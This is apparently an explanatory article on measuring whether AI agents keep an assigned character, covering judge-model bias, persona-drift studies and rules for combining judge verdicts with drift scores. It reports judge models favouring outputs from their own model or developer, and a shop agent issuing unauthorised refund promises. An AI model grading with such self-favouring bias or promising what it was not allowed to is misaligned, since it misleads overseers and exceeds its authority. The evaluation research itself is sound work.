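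A judge model can unfairly favour its own output without recognising it. In a comment on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, one reader points out that a judge in effect answers the question again and compares the results. Two copies of the same model tend to give the same answer, so the judge is more likely to mark its own model's work correct. A second copy of the shop agent's model could therefore repeat the agent's mistake about what counts as a promise, even if nothing in the transcript shows which model wrote it.

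To tell bias from a deserved preference, an evaluator needs to compare outputs of equal quality from different sources. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports such a comparison, though it compares critiques by models with critiques by people, not a judge's own work with that of others. An untrained judge gave scores of at least .9 to 29% of worthless critiques written by models, but to only 10% of equally worthless ones written by people. After training, on one set of test data, the judge gave none of the worthless model-written critiques a score that high.

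The gap may overstate the bias, because judge models filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset. The worthless ones that remained were partly selected for looking good to a judge. Still, an agent's transcript is largely model-written, so a judge that rates such text too highly would tend to pass too many transcripts.

The shop could follow Contreras's rule that no judge rates a model from its own developer. That removes the most direct form of self-preference, but a judge from another developer may still share the model's errors. The Decoder reports experiments in which judges tended to favour models that made errors similar to their own. The shop should therefore test a judge on old conversations that careful readers have already marked, as it would test the agent's log entries.

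## What happened when both were applied to the same responses

Testing a judge on marked conversations shows how often it is wrong, but not why a verdict and a score conflict on a new conversation. Three 2026 studies help explain such conflicts because each measured the same agents in more than one way. One followed coding assistants through long work sessions, another gave agents invented identities, and the third tested AI companions. Their numbers are differences between grades, counts of words or names, and questionnaire results, rather than the embedding distances described earlier.

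### Coding assistants in long sessions

Ding and colleagues collected 57 work sessions from 29 users of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. To test an assistant partway through a session, they copied the conversation up to that point, gave the copy one probe and then discarded the copy, so that no probe could affect the session or the answer to a later probe.

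Their main results come from five of their 25 probes, which concern coding, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences in the usual assistant manner got a 3, and one that committed to a preference without hedging got a 0. The same model also answered each probe after filler of equal length, and the two grades give the drift gap at that point in the session:

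drift gap = average over the probes of (grade after filler − grade after the real session).

If the five answers get 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 after filler (average 2.4) and 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 after the session (average 1.6), the gap is 0.8. A positive gap means the real session moved the model further from its assistant manner than length alone would.

The comparison between models used one session of 1,242 user turns and tested 23 models, nearly all at 12 points. Seventeen models had an average gap of at least .30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of .83, while Claude Opus 4.1 (−.05) and Command R7B (−.15) showed no drift. All 23 models read the same transcript, which a Claude model had written, so for every other model the gap partly measures how readily it picks up another model's manner.

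The drift often began early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of .68 after one step of the session, and the gap was only .16 larger after 1,500 steps. An evaluator who used the model's first reply as the reference would have missed most of the gap.

The same grades can also be converted into pass or fail verdicts. Ding and colleagues set no pass mark, but if a model needed an average grade of at least 2 after the real session, defined in the rubric as mostly assistant-like, their 23 models would divide as follows.

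| | Gap below .30 | Gap of .30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 5 | 3 |
| **Fail** | 1 | 14 |

The verdict and the drift gap conflict for four models, even though both come from the same judge's grades of the same answers. The verdict compares a model's average with a fixed standard, while the gap compares its average after the coding session with its average after filler. GPT-4o's average fell from 2.95 after filler to 2.57 after the session, so it drifted but still passed comfortably. Opus 4.1 averaged 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session, so it failed without drifting. Five of the 14 models that failed with a large gap also averaged below 2 after filler, so they would have failed without the coding session.

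### When the judge changes

GPT-5 regraded 190 of the answers, from 19 of the models. The two judges gave the same grade 61.1% of the time and were within one grade of each other 93.7% of the time. Kappa was .42, while the rank correlation, which compares how the judges ordered the answers, was .75. Kappa is lower because it counts a 2 against a 3 as a full disagreement, even if the judges ordered the answers similarly.

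The average drift gap was .32 under both judges. Changing the judge can affect a drift gap less than a verdict. If the new judge marks every answer half a point lower, both scores in the subtraction fall equally and the gap stays the same, but a verdict would change wherever the lower score fell below the pass mark.

However, a judge's strictness doesn't always cancel out. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was .17 with the main judge. Across five judges from different model families, the gap ranged from −.12 to .17, and their consensus was .04, about 1% of the scale. Whether Sonnet 5 appeared to have drifted at all depended on the judge. This could happen if a judge's strictness varies with the kind of answer, for example if one judge marks down hedging and another marks down stated preferences.

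The five judges agreed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models can also differ widely. In September 2026, the main judge found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. The evidence therefore supports ranking models more strongly than it supports estimating how far a weakly drifting model has moved.

### How independent the word count is

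Ding and colleagues counted six wording features to check the drift without a judge. They combined the features using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix that varies most between answers. This mix accounted for 35% of the variation across 600 answers, and the judge had more often graded answers that scored high on it as drifted. They take this as evidence that the drift wasn't a product of the judge's grading.

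The count doesn't use the judge's grades, but it isn't independent of the rubric. The rubric gives its top grade to a hedged answer, such as one that begins "I don't have personal preferences", and the word list counts "I don't have" as a hedge. A committed first-person preference gets the lowest grade, and the list counts "my favorite" and "I love" as expressive. If it is a mistake to treat a stated preference as a loss of character, that mistake affects both measures. Their agreement shows that the answers changed in the way the rubric describes, but not that the rubric correctly defines keeping character.

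The word list also causes errors. One answer that received the top grade offers to share what "I find interesting" about different languages, which matches "I find" on the expressive list. To count as a commitment, an answer must contain an expressive phrase, no hedge and a name from a fixed list. Python and Rust are on that list but Haskell isn't, so an answer that names only Haskell as its favourite language can't count.

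Length, paragraph breaks and dashes are less closely related to the rubric's definition. A check that used only those three features would be more independent of the rubric, though it would provide less information about character.

### Format rules and tool calls

In a more independent check, 12 of the 23 models were asked to output one bash command (an instruction typed at a computer's command prompt) with no introduction or markdown formatting. A program tested whether the reply was a single bare line. After the coding session, most models from companies other than Anthropic followed the rule, although several wrote far more than they had after filler. The four Anthropic models broke it more often.

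| Model | Drift gap on the probes | Gap in compliance with the format rule | Reply length compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | .83 | 52.9 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | .72 | 20.3 points | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | .63 | 37.9 points | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | −.05 | 17.5 points | 7.9 times |

The lengths are medians from the main session, and the compliance figures combine three sessions. The measures clearly conflict for Opus 4.1, which showed no drift on the probes but broke the format rule more often and wrote nearly eight times as much. Across these four models, output gets longer as the drift gap gets smaller, although Ding and colleagues observe that stronger drift can coincide with longer output.

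An attempted repair gives better evidence that the probes and the format rule measure different things. With Sonnet 5, the researchers inserted a short exchange after the coding session. One version reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a terse reply. Another had the same structure but was about unit conversions. The format tasks were new, such as writing a small data file with its entries in a fixed order, and programs scored them.

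| Inserted exchange | Average grade on the probes | Format tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 82.1% |
| Reminder about being an assistant | 2.91 | 90.2% |
| Unit conversions | 2.00 | 89.4% |

Unit conversions repaired the format about as well as the reminder did, but they raised the probe grades much less. The reminder had an advantage on the probes because it instructed the model to disclaim preferences, which raises the grade under the rubric. Nearly all the format failures were otherwise correct answers wrapped in code formatting. That would matter a great deal to a shop whose software reads the agent's replies, but it would be odd to call it a change of character.

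Tool calls seemed to show the opposite effect. The researchers scored how closely three models matched the details of the recorded call at 25 points in the session where the assistant's next step was to use a tool. The models scored between .15 and .22 higher after an excerpt from the real session than after an equally long excerpt from an unrelated GPT session.

A drifted context helped with tool calls but damaged the format of chat replies. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain in tool calls was .32 when the excerpt concerned the same kind of task as the next call, and only .02 when it didn't. Ding and colleagues conclude that the gain came from useful details in the context, such as file paths and error messages, rather than from drift. When missing or unreadable tool calls count as zero, the gain is between .07 and .14 and is statistically significant for only one of the three models.

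Activation measurements also diverged from the judge's grades in an experiment on Qwen 3 32B. Pushing the activations back along the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues restored the projection, but the grades did not recover and tended to fall. The experiment tested only four strengths at one layer, and nobody checked whether the stronger pushes made the writing worse. Lu and colleagues had reduced harmful replies by limiting activations along the same axis, so the axis may matter more for harm than for hedging about a favourite language.

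### Identity facts that an agent recalls but leaves out

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested agents that had an invented identity stored in their private files. Each of the 16 identities included a name, a mission, some values, a set way to address a collaborator and a "direct parent", the identity immediately before it in an invented lineage. In the test, called PAI-Bench, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) each answered 32 probes per identity in fresh conversations, which gave 1,536 responses.

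In one probe, the agent was asked directly to name its parent, and the parent's name appeared in all 48 responses. In another, it was asked to describe itself in four sentences covering who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator. The parent's name appeared in only 1 of these 48 descriptions, the agent's own name in 14 and the form of address in 42.

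An evaluator who used the direct question would pass every agent on this fact, while one who used the portrait would fail almost all of them. The string check correctly found the name in every answer to the direct question and correctly reported it missing from nearly all the portraits. But the portrait prompt never mentioned a parent. It asked where the agent came from, which people often answer with a town, while the rubric required the direct parent.

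Zhao and Zhao tested how much the prompt's wording mattered by giving Luna eight of the identities again. When the prompt explicitly asked for the name, parent, mission and form of address, 7 of 8 portraits contained the name, parent and form of address, compared with none under the original wording. Both prompts asked for four sentences, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The agent's files also contained a label for the software "body" in which the identity ran, which had appeared in 39 of the 48 portraits. Replacing that label in the startup text raised the number of portraits with the agent's own name from 1 of 8 to 7 of 8, while the parent still appeared in none. The researchers designed these follow-ups after seeing the first results and used one response per condition. The follow-ups are good evidence that the prompt affects which facts an agent mentions, but weak evidence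 about how often.

How well the agents recalled their identities was also a poor guide to how they behaved. On the eight identities that weren't based on mixtures of real people, Luna scored 75.9% for recall and Sol 77.7%, so a recall test alone would have made them look almost equally faithful. On probes where the agent had to apply its values and working habits, Luna scored 56.2% and Sol 79.7%.

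### Two judges and a string check

Judge models graded the PAI-Bench responses 0, .25, .5, .75 or 1. GPT-6 Astra was the main judge, and Claude Opus 5 also graded 768 of the responses. The two judges gave the same grade to 371 of these, or 48%. Their grades differed by one step on 281 responses and by more than one step on the other 116.

Claude's scores averaged 12.5 percentage points lower than the other judge's, which is half a step on the grading scale. Because both judges graded identical responses, the agents' behaviour can't explain the difference. Anyone who changed judges from one month to the next could mistake a difference like this for drift.

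Astra and the tested agents all come from OpenAI, so Astra may have favoured its own developer's models. Or Claude may have been stricter. The comparison doesn't distinguish these explanations, because Claude's grades are no more authoritative than Astra's.

Using a string check to settle such disputes introduces other errors. The exact wording of the mission appeared in none of the 48 self-portraits, but Zhao and Zhao don't count these as failures because an agent could have paraphrased its mission faithfully. They also note that an agent can pass a check for its parent's name by quoting the name or denying it. Similarly, if the shop searched for "promise a refund", it would miss "you'll have your money back by Friday" and flag "I can't promise a refund".

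The rubric told the judge to give a 0 to any response that lacked certain elements, such as an explicit decision or a required name, but the software accepted whatever grade the judge returned. When Zhao and Zhao enforced some of these requirements by using string checks to set grades to 0, Astra's average scores fell by 2.8 to 7.4 points, depending on the agent and the set of identities. Astra had therefore given credit to some responses that failed the checks, but it is hard to tell whether Astra or the string checks were wrong in those cases.

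Astra broke the rubric if the decision really was missing, but it may have been right if the agent stated its decision in other words and the string check was too literal. Zhao and Zhao use the lowered scores to test how sensitive the results are, and keep the original grades as well.

### Questionnaires and conversations with companions

People return to AI companion chatbots for company, so when a chatbot loses its character, the user can lose something they value. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit et al., 2026) describes ANCHOR, a test built from 2,008 synthetic conversations that cover 27 personas, four models, nine interaction schedules and three ways of giving the companion a memory.

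ANCHOR uses a 102-item questionnaire and judgments of individual turns to measure whether the persona survived. Neither the models nor the memory settings reliably preserved the personas. The questionnaire results disagreed with behaviour in the turns, varied between aspects of the persona, and depended on the evaluator. A questionnaire score still depends on judgment if somebody has to decide whether each answer fits the character.

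Such a disagreement could arise in two ways. A companion persona might describe its boundaries correctly but abandon them when a user presses, in which case its behavior needs fixing. Or it might keep its boundaries in conversation but answer a questionnaire like a generic assistant, in which case the questionnaire needs fixing. An average over many personas could include both cases.

A separate part of ANCHOR consisted of 110 questions about how the conversations had developed. Accuracy averaged 44.4%, and recall of the user's state was near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A companion could therefore keep its voice and values but lose track of the person it is talking to. Venkit and colleagues recommend reporting persona and recall separately instead of combining them into one stability score.

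Synthetic conversations also don't show how a companion would behave in a relationship that lasts for months. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses the messages that ten people sent to an AI companion over months, and links every test item to the messages it is based on. An evaluator could use links like these to check whether two judges interpreted the same message differently or relied on different messages.

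### Sorting the disagreements by cause

The disagreements in these studies fall under four causes, which an evaluator can check in different ways.

| Cause | Clearest example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different material | Agents named their parent in direct answers and left it out of self-portraits | Apply both measures to the same responses |
| Different standard | GPT-4o passed a fixed mark but scored lower than it had after filler | Score the responses again against one standard |
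| Judge error | An output limit cut short some of GPT-5's work as a judge | Reread the response and the judge's full output |
| Metric error | The commitment count can't register a preference for Haskell | Read responses that the count includes and leaves out |

Many of the disagreements came from differences in material or standards, so both measures could be right. For example, the probes and the bash command tested different conduct, and the fixed mark and the drift gap applied different standards to the same grades. A better judge or word list would not have removed these disagreements.

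All 144 responses to PAI-Bench's safety probes contained wording typical of a refusal, but the rubric for those probes also graded how well the agent expressed its identity. An agent could therefore refuse a harmful request and still get a low grade. If read as a verdict on safety alone, that grade would seem to conflict with the refusal count, although the two measured different things.

Some apparent disagreements came from having too few answers. In an early comparison of judges on Haiku 4.5, the gap was .80 with Sonnet 4.6 as judge and −.20 with GPT-5. That comparison used only five probes, each with one answer after filler and one after the real session, and it was also affected by the output limit. When Ding and colleagues repeated it with 25 wordings of each probe and a higher output limit, the gap was .90 with Sonnet 4.6 and .82 with GPT-5.

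Too little data can also make judges agree on the wrong result. For DeepSeek V3, both judges found a gap of −1.00 in the small sample, which would mean the coding session had made the model much more assistant-like. With 25 answers per probe, the gaps were .44 and .54. The model's host had returned some empty outputs in the first test, and both judges graded the same remaining answers, so adding a second judge couldn't correct the problem.

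Several of these disagreements could have more than one cause. The 12.5-point gap between Astra and Claude could reflect different standards, errors by either judge, or both. Astra gave credit to some responses that lacked a required string, which could be an error by the judge or in the metric. In ANCHOR, the disagreement could come partly from the difference in material between the questionnaire and the turns, and partly from the choice of evaluator, because the questionnaire result changes with the evaluator. With Qwen, the Assistant Axis may measure something other than the manner described in the rubric, or the steering may have damaged the answers.

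Human grades would help separate judge errors from metric errors, but Zhao and Zhao had no human-validity study. Ding and colleagues compared their judge with other judge models and with programs. Those comparisons can't show whether a person would say the assistant had lost its character. In PAI-Bench, people could grade a subset, starting with the 116 responses on which Astra and Claude were more than one step apart. They should also read some of the 371 responses with identical grades, since the judges may have made the same mistake.

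Human graders would still need a shared standard. Whoever specified the agent's identity has to decide whether leaving out the parent counts as a failure, preferably before anyone grades the portraits.

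## Deciding about one transcript when verdict and score disagree

Even when everyone grades by the same standard, a transcript can still come back with a pass and a high drift score. The shop then has to decide whether to treat it as a failure. If it decides case by case, whoever is deciding can simply believe the result they prefer, so it needs a rule. Four are worth comparing:

- **The verdict prevails.** The shop fails a transcript only if the reader fails it.
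- **The score prevails.** The shop fails a transcript whenever its drift score is above the threshold, which sets off an alarm.
- **Either can block.** The shop fails a transcript if the reader fails it or the alarm goes off.
- **An alarm brings in a second reader.** This reader hasn't seen the first verdict, and the shop fails the transcript if either reader does. Without an alarm, the first verdict stands.

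Doctors also combine pairs of tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the third rule the OR rule, or "believe the positive". A positive is a sign of disease, so it corresponds to a fail here. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative signals block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, follows the same logic.

### What each rule costs

Suppose the agent loses its character in 10% of transcripts. The reader passes 95% of the transcripts where the agent kept its character (the sensitivity) but fails only 50% of those where it didn't (the specificity). The alarm goes off for 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so within each group the reader is just as likely to be wrong when the alarm is right as when it is wrong.

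Out of 1,000 transcripts, the model lost its character in 100 and kept it in 900. The reader passes 50 of the 100 and 855 of the 900, and the alarm then divides each group again.

| Result | Lost | Kept | Chance that the agent lost its character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no alarm | 50 × .2 = 10 | 855 × .8 = 684 | 10/694 = 1% |
| Pass, alarm | 50 × .8 = 40 | 855 × .2 = 171 | 40/211 = 19% |
| Fail, no alarm | 50 × .2 = 10 | 45 × .8 = 36 | 10/46 = 22% |
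| Fail, alarm | 50 × .8 = 40 | 45 × .2 = 9 | 40/49 = 82% |

The chance of a lapse is about one in five whichever way the verdict and score disagree. That is twice the 10% the shop started with, but the agent still probably kept its character. With these figures, there is little reason to favor either the verdict or the score as a rule.

The percentages depend heavily on how common lapses are. If the agent lost its character in only 1% of transcripts, a transcript with a pass and an alarm would have a 2% chance of containing a lapse, and even one with a fail and an alarm would have only a 29% chance.

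The same counts show how many mistakes each rule makes.

| Rule | Faults missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict prevails | 50 | 45 |
| The score prevails | 20 | 180 |
| Either can block | 10 | 216 |
| An alarm brings in a second reader | 30 | 54 |

The last row assumes that the second reader is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. The second reader catches 20 of the 40 lost transcripts with a pass and an alarm. The other 20 get through, along with the 10 lost transcripts that set off no alarm. The second reader also wrongly fails about 9 of the 171 kept transcripts with a pass and an alarm, which brings the false alarms to 54.

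The second reader helps only because a fail from either reader counts. If the second verdict replaced the first, the shop would miss 50 faults and raise 45 false alarms, the same as with no second reading. The alarm goes off for 260 transcripts, so the shop needs 13 second readings for each extra fault it finds.

Leaving that work aside, the choice depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. Compared with using a second reader, letting either signal block catches 20 more faults but raises 162 more false alarms, so it is the better rule if a missed fault is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Letting the score prevail is never the best choice here, because one of the two rules below it in the table always does less harm overall.

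The shop could also fail a transcript only when the reader fails it and the alarm goes off. This would produce 69 mistakes, fewer than any of the four rules, but 60 of them would be missed faults. It would suit a shop that cares much more about wrongly blaming its agent than about unauthorised refunds.

### When the errors are shared

The verdict's errors and the score's errors are probably not independent. A reader can miss a polite refund promise in a long paragraph about delivery, and the same promise can barely change the embedding. A gentler reply to a grieving customer can push the drift score past its threshold and also lead a strict reader to fail the transcript, although the agent did nothing wrong.

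Suppose the reader and the alarm are each as accurate as before, but they both miss 16 of the lost transcripts instead of 10, and both wrongly flag 27 of the kept ones instead of 9. The chances of a lapse become:

| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, no alarm | 10/694 = 1.4% | 16/718 = 2.2% |
| Pass, alarm | 40/211 = 19% | 34/187 = 18% |
| Fail, no alarm | 10/46 = 22% | 4/22 = 18% |
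| Fail, alarm | 40/49 = 82% | 46/73 = 63% |

In this example, shared errors mostly weaken the evidence when the verdict and the score agree. They lower the probability that a transcript with a fail and an alarm is really a failure from 82% to 63%, so more than a third of such transcripts are fine.

Blocking a transcript when either signal flags it now misses 16 faults instead of 10. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, describe the same loss when vets treat an animal as infected if either of two tests is positive. But however closely the errors are related, this rule can't miss more than the 20 faults that the alarm misses alone. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a similar limit for false alarms, which can't exceed the two separate rates added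 together. Here that is 5% plus 20%, or 25%, which is 225 transcripts.

The rule with a second reader is more vulnerable to shared errors, because the second reader sees exactly the transcripts the first may have misjudged. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to err together, the second detects fewer of the cases the first missed.

We can calculate the size of the loss for the shop. Each reader misses half of the lost transcripts. If the correlation between their errors on those transcripts is *r*, both miss .25 + .25*r* of them. The second reader therefore misses (.25 + .25*r*)/.5 = .5 + .5*r* of those the first missed. If the alarm doesn't affect this correlation, the second reader catches 20 × (1 − *r*) of the 40 lost transcripts with a pass and an alarm.

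*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. It found an average correlation of .53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and .34 between those from different families. With those correlations, the second reader would catch about 9 of the 40 faults if it came from the same family as the first, or about 13 if it came from a different one, instead of 20.

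Choosing a judge from another developer may not help even that much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judge models choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at .56 on average, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across the six frontier judges they tested, errors were about as closely correlated between models from different developers (.42) as between Gemini models (.40).

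The errors of frontier judges had a correlation of only .07 with those of small open-weight models, so a small model as second reader would catch about 19 of the 40. But the small models chose correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 92% for the three frontier judges from different developers. A second reader that makes different errors is of little use if it is also much less accurate. If the first reader is a judge model, a careful person is probably a better second reader, at least for the transcripts that matter most.

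More judges don't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of .391. By the usual formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For these nine, that is 9/(1 + 8 × .391) = 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

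Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but the people often disagreed. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings, and verdicts on character have the same problem.

### Expert judgement and fixed formulas

Psychologists have long argued about whether an expert or a formula should make the final decision. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared the two at tasks such as predicting how well students would do, and concluded that formulas generally did better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the expert's method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion, and the formula's as a fixed procedure such as an equation.

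Both methods start from the same data, which can include an interviewer's ratings. The dispute is about how to combine that data, so it is less relevant to whether a manager should trust the reader or the drift score than to whether a manager who has both should weigh them by feel or follow a rule.

The largest comparison favours the rule, though not in every case. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

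The formulas can be simple. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared people's predictions with those of formulas that put every item of information on a common scale and added the items with equal weights. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with what happened. The last column is for formulas whose weights were derived from one set of cases and tested on others.

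| What they predicted | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient's diagnosis would be neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, as judged by students in Illinois | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, as judged by students in Oregon | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .48 | .38 |

The .19 in the last row is imprecise, because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes the formula's .48. The grade predictions are more convincing, since 80 people made them in Illinois and 41 in Oregon.

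Dawes explains the results by saying that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at putting it together. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and gave each case an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival.

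This suggests that the shop could ask readers narrow questions, such as whether a sentence promises a refund, and then apply a rule to their answers to decide what follows. If the shop has few labelled transcripts, weighting the answers equally is a sensible start. Dawes says that fitted weights need perhaps 15 or 20 cases for each item of information before they beat equal ones.

Some critics objected that correlations don't reflect how much harm different mistakes do. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best from a group, as when a university fills its places, so they need a good ranking. But the shop passes or fails each transcript separately, so it still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more fault.

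### Facts that the formula leaves out

Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is decisive, but the formula leaves it out because broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

Once the refund promise at turn 31 is confirmed, the 22% chance for a fail verdict without an alarm no longer applies, because that figure covers fail verdicts in general, before anyone has checked the quotation.

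The danger is that people find too many broken-leg exceptions. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although it had done better than clinicians. Those errors didn't show that the clinicians would have made fewer. People also remember a striking case that a formula got wrong more easily than the many ordinary cases it got right.

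An exception should therefore be based on a fact that is decisive by itself and that someone else can check. "It promised a refund here" would justify an exception, but "the tone seemed fine to me" would not. The shop can also write the exceptions it expects into the rule, for example by failing every transcript with a confirmed refund promise, regardless of its drift score.

### When there is no later outcome

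The main limit on the analogy is that the psychologists could check predictions against independent outcomes, such as students' grades or how long patients lived. A conversation in which the agent was slightly too casual has no comparable outcome, so nobody can say that a drift score is 10% more accurate than a reader.

Some parts of a character, though not a formal manner, can be checked against later events. If the agent promised a refund, the customer may later ask for it, and the shop can look for such claims in its records. This check misses customers who never ask, but it doesn't depend on the reader or the score.

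Careful human labels can stand in for an outcome, as faculty ratings of students did in one of Dawes's examples. Those ratings were opinions too, but they came later, from people who had got to know the students, and an average of nearly six people rated each student. The shop could likewise ask several readers to study a sample of transcripts at length without seeing the earlier verdicts or scores. It would then learn how well a quick verdict and a drift score predict a careful reading, but not whether the careful readers had the right idea of "formal".

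Dawes also considers qualities that nobody can measure, such as whether a student will fulfil their professional potential. He suggests that a formula can still be useful if people know which information points in the right direction. The case for a formula then rests partly on consistency, because a fixed rule treats two identical transcripts alike. The shop can also examine the rule and argue about it. However, the 10% advantage comes from studies of things that researchers could check.

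### A procedure for one transcript

The shop can protect itself from the most avoidable mistakes by doing things in a fixed order:

1. Before anyone reads the transcripts, write down what counts as a lapse, the drift threshold and the rule for disagreements.
2. Give the reader the whole transcript and the written standard, but not the drift score.
3. Require the reader to quote the turns that support the verdict.
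4. Save the verdict and the score before anyone compares them.
5. If the rule calls for a second reader, give that person or model the whole transcript without the first verdict or the score.
6. Then let the readers see everything and discuss it. Record the final decision separately, with the reason, and leave the original results unchanged.

The first step keeps the shop from adjusting its standard to suit a result. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Both sides argued about particular bullets and mixed up policy with ballistics. Two researchers separated the questions by asking policymakers what a bullet should achieve and having ballistics experts rate the bullets on each of those points. Likewise, the shop's managers should decide whether "No worries!" breaks the rule on formality, and readers should report whether the agent wrote it.

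Experimental evidence also supports fixing the standard. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested a method in which a model turns a rubric into a fixed checklist and judges each text against it with evidence. The model's scores are then adjusted to match human ones. On student essays scored with GPT-4o-mini, agreement with people was .71 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. It fell to .68 without the fixed checklist, .68 without the evidence and .66 without the last part of the adjustment.

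Hong and colleagues found that removing any of the three lowered agreement on all four of their datasets. But many of the differences were small compared with the margins of error, and none of the tasks involved character. They also warn that a fixed checklist preserves the faults of a vague rubric.

The shop hides the score because readers tend to look harder for a fault when they know the alarm went off, and may skim when they know it didn't. The verdict would then partly repeat the score, and the calculation behind the 19% would count the same evidence twice. The reader can still explain a high score, but only after recording the first verdict.

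If the shop sends only the transcripts that the first reader passed, the second reader can guess the first verdict. Sending every transcript with an alarm, whatever the first verdict, avoids this. Adding a few without an alarm keeps the second reader from assuming that every transcript is suspicious.

In the third step, a reader who gives a pass should still quote every turn that mentions refunds or money back and explain why none of them contains a promise. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the transcript and search for mentions the reader left out.

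The quotations shouldn't replace the transcript, though. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons that people had already judged. Asking the models for criteria and exact evidence barely changed their agreement with people, which stayed at about 76%. But when the models collected evidence in one call and decided from that record alone in a second, agreement fell to 72% for Claude and 70% for GPT-5. Changing the order of the answers also changed the models' choices more often in this setup.

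Singh's final call lost access to the answers and had to work from a frozen record made by an earlier call, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the results worse. Still, a second reader who sees only the first reader's quotations can't find a promise that the first reader missed.

Saving both results before the discussion keeps people from believing afterwards that they had suspected the right answer all along. Dawes recommends that clinicians record their own predictions so that their failures are as easy to recall as their successes. The shop can also use the records to replace the invented figures in the worked example with its own. To do that, it needs to carefully read a random sample of transcripts from all four combinations of verdict and alarm, including passes without an alarm, which nobody would otherwise reread. The same sample can help correct a pass rate over many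 transcripts.

If a judge model with the accuracy in the example passed the shop's 40-turn transcript but the alarm went off, the chance of a lapse would be 19%, and the transcript would go to a second reader. If that reader passed it too, the chance would fall to 11%, assuming independent errors, and the shop would let the pass stand. If the second reader failed it, the chance would rise to 70%, and the shop could check for a lapse directly by reading the sentence the reader had quoted from turn 31.

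## Estimating a true pass rate from many imperfect verdicts

A rule for single transcripts doesn't measure how often the shop's agent keeps its character overall. Suppose a judge model reads 1,000 transcripts and passes 800. That 80% pass rate includes the judge's mistakes, so the true rate may be quite different. If people label a modest number of the same transcripts, the shop can estimate how much those mistakes changed the rate and correct it.

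### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The judge's passes come from two groups: transcripts where the agent kept its character and the judge noticed, and transcripts where the agent lost it and the judge didn't. So

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity),

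and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models. If a judge with a sensitivity of .95 and a specificity of .50 passes 80% of transcripts, the true rate is (.80 + .50 − 1) / (.95 + .50 − 1) = .30/.45, or about 67%. As a check, if the agent kept its character in 667 of 1,000 transcripts, the judge would pass about 633 of those and about 167 of the other 333, which makes 800.

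A judge with these error rates overstates the true pass rate when that rate is below 91% and understates it above 91%. At 91%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

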